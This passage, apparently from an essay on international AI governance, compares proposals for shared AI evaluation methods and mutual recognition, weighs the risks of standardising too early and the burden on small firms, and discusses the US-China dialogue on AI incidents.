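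*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, is more general. It recommends balancing standard tests with local needs, testing throughout a system's life, training qualified examiners, fitting tests to each company's role and consulting widely. These steps would help create good methods and competent examiners. They don't include an agreement between regulators, so a country could follow all five and still repeat every test done abroad.

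| Proposal | Shared method | Who would assess | What would build trust between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's technical standards | Common measures of automated research, oversight and incidents | Each government decides | Cooperation between safety institutes |
| Perplexity | A formula, but no shared text yet | Developers score their own models so far | Published scores |
| Successive thresholds | Perplexity as a suggested measure, with no first limit | Not specified | Not specified |
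| Microsoft's framework | Compatible specifications and standards of evidence | Developers, qualified outsiders and governments | Joint tests and agreed qualifications |
| Five-step roadmap | Standard tests with local adaptations | Qualified examiners | Wide consultation |

### The case against agreeing too early

An international standard can make a weak evaluation method harder to replace. The roadmap itself cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current evaluations often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world. If 30 countries wrote today's tests into their agreements, changing the tests might take years, and developers could keep passing them after they no longer measured anything important.

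Supporters can answer that countries don't have to standardise everything at once. They could agree now on how to record the model version, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use, and keep improving the test itself. An expiry date would force them to review each method. This argument is convincing for reporting rules but much weaker for pass marks, because governments would find it politically awkward to raise a pass mark that their own companies had already met.

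Harmonisation could also favour large companies. OpenAI belongs to the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI and a NIST-led consortium, and it helped found Appia and the Frontier Model Forum. Its experience is valuable to these groups, but a start-up with 20 employees can't attend all the meetings where larger competitors shape the rules. In 2006, the computer specialist David A. Wheeler raised a similar objection to the Common Criteria, suggesting that its process discriminated against open-source projects.

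The roadmap argues the opposite, that standard tests lower costs and help new companies enter the market. Lehane would apply frontier requirements only to a few well-funded laboratories. Both sides may be right, but about different companies. A small developer selling in five countries gains if one assessment replaces five, while one selling only at home gains nothing and may have to pay for a more elaborate test.

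A third worry is that governments would lose the freedom to set their own limits. A country with weak hospitals might reasonably accept less biological risk than its neighbours. Countries could meet most of this objection by accepting each other's evidence but not each other's verdicts, and OpenAI's proposal explicitly leaves legal decisions to national governments. In practice, a small country might still find it hard to reject a model that the US and the EU had both approved.

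### The US and China

American leadership would help with countries that already work with CAISI, but China isn't among the countries whose institutes OpenAI proposes to build on. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asks whether Beijing would trust the US to define global standards. Beijing has little reason to, particularly when the US restricts its access to advanced chips.

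The US and China have at least begun to discuss AI incidents. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026). After a summit later that month, the US announced a dialogue and an incident channel, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the presidents met in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026).

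An incident channel needs much less trust than mutual recognition, because each side reports its own emergencies and never has to rely on the other's laboratories. The two sides do need to agree on what counts as serious. But countries can share a standard without accepting each other's assessments. In computer security, China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but has never joined the arrangement under which countries accept each other's certificates.
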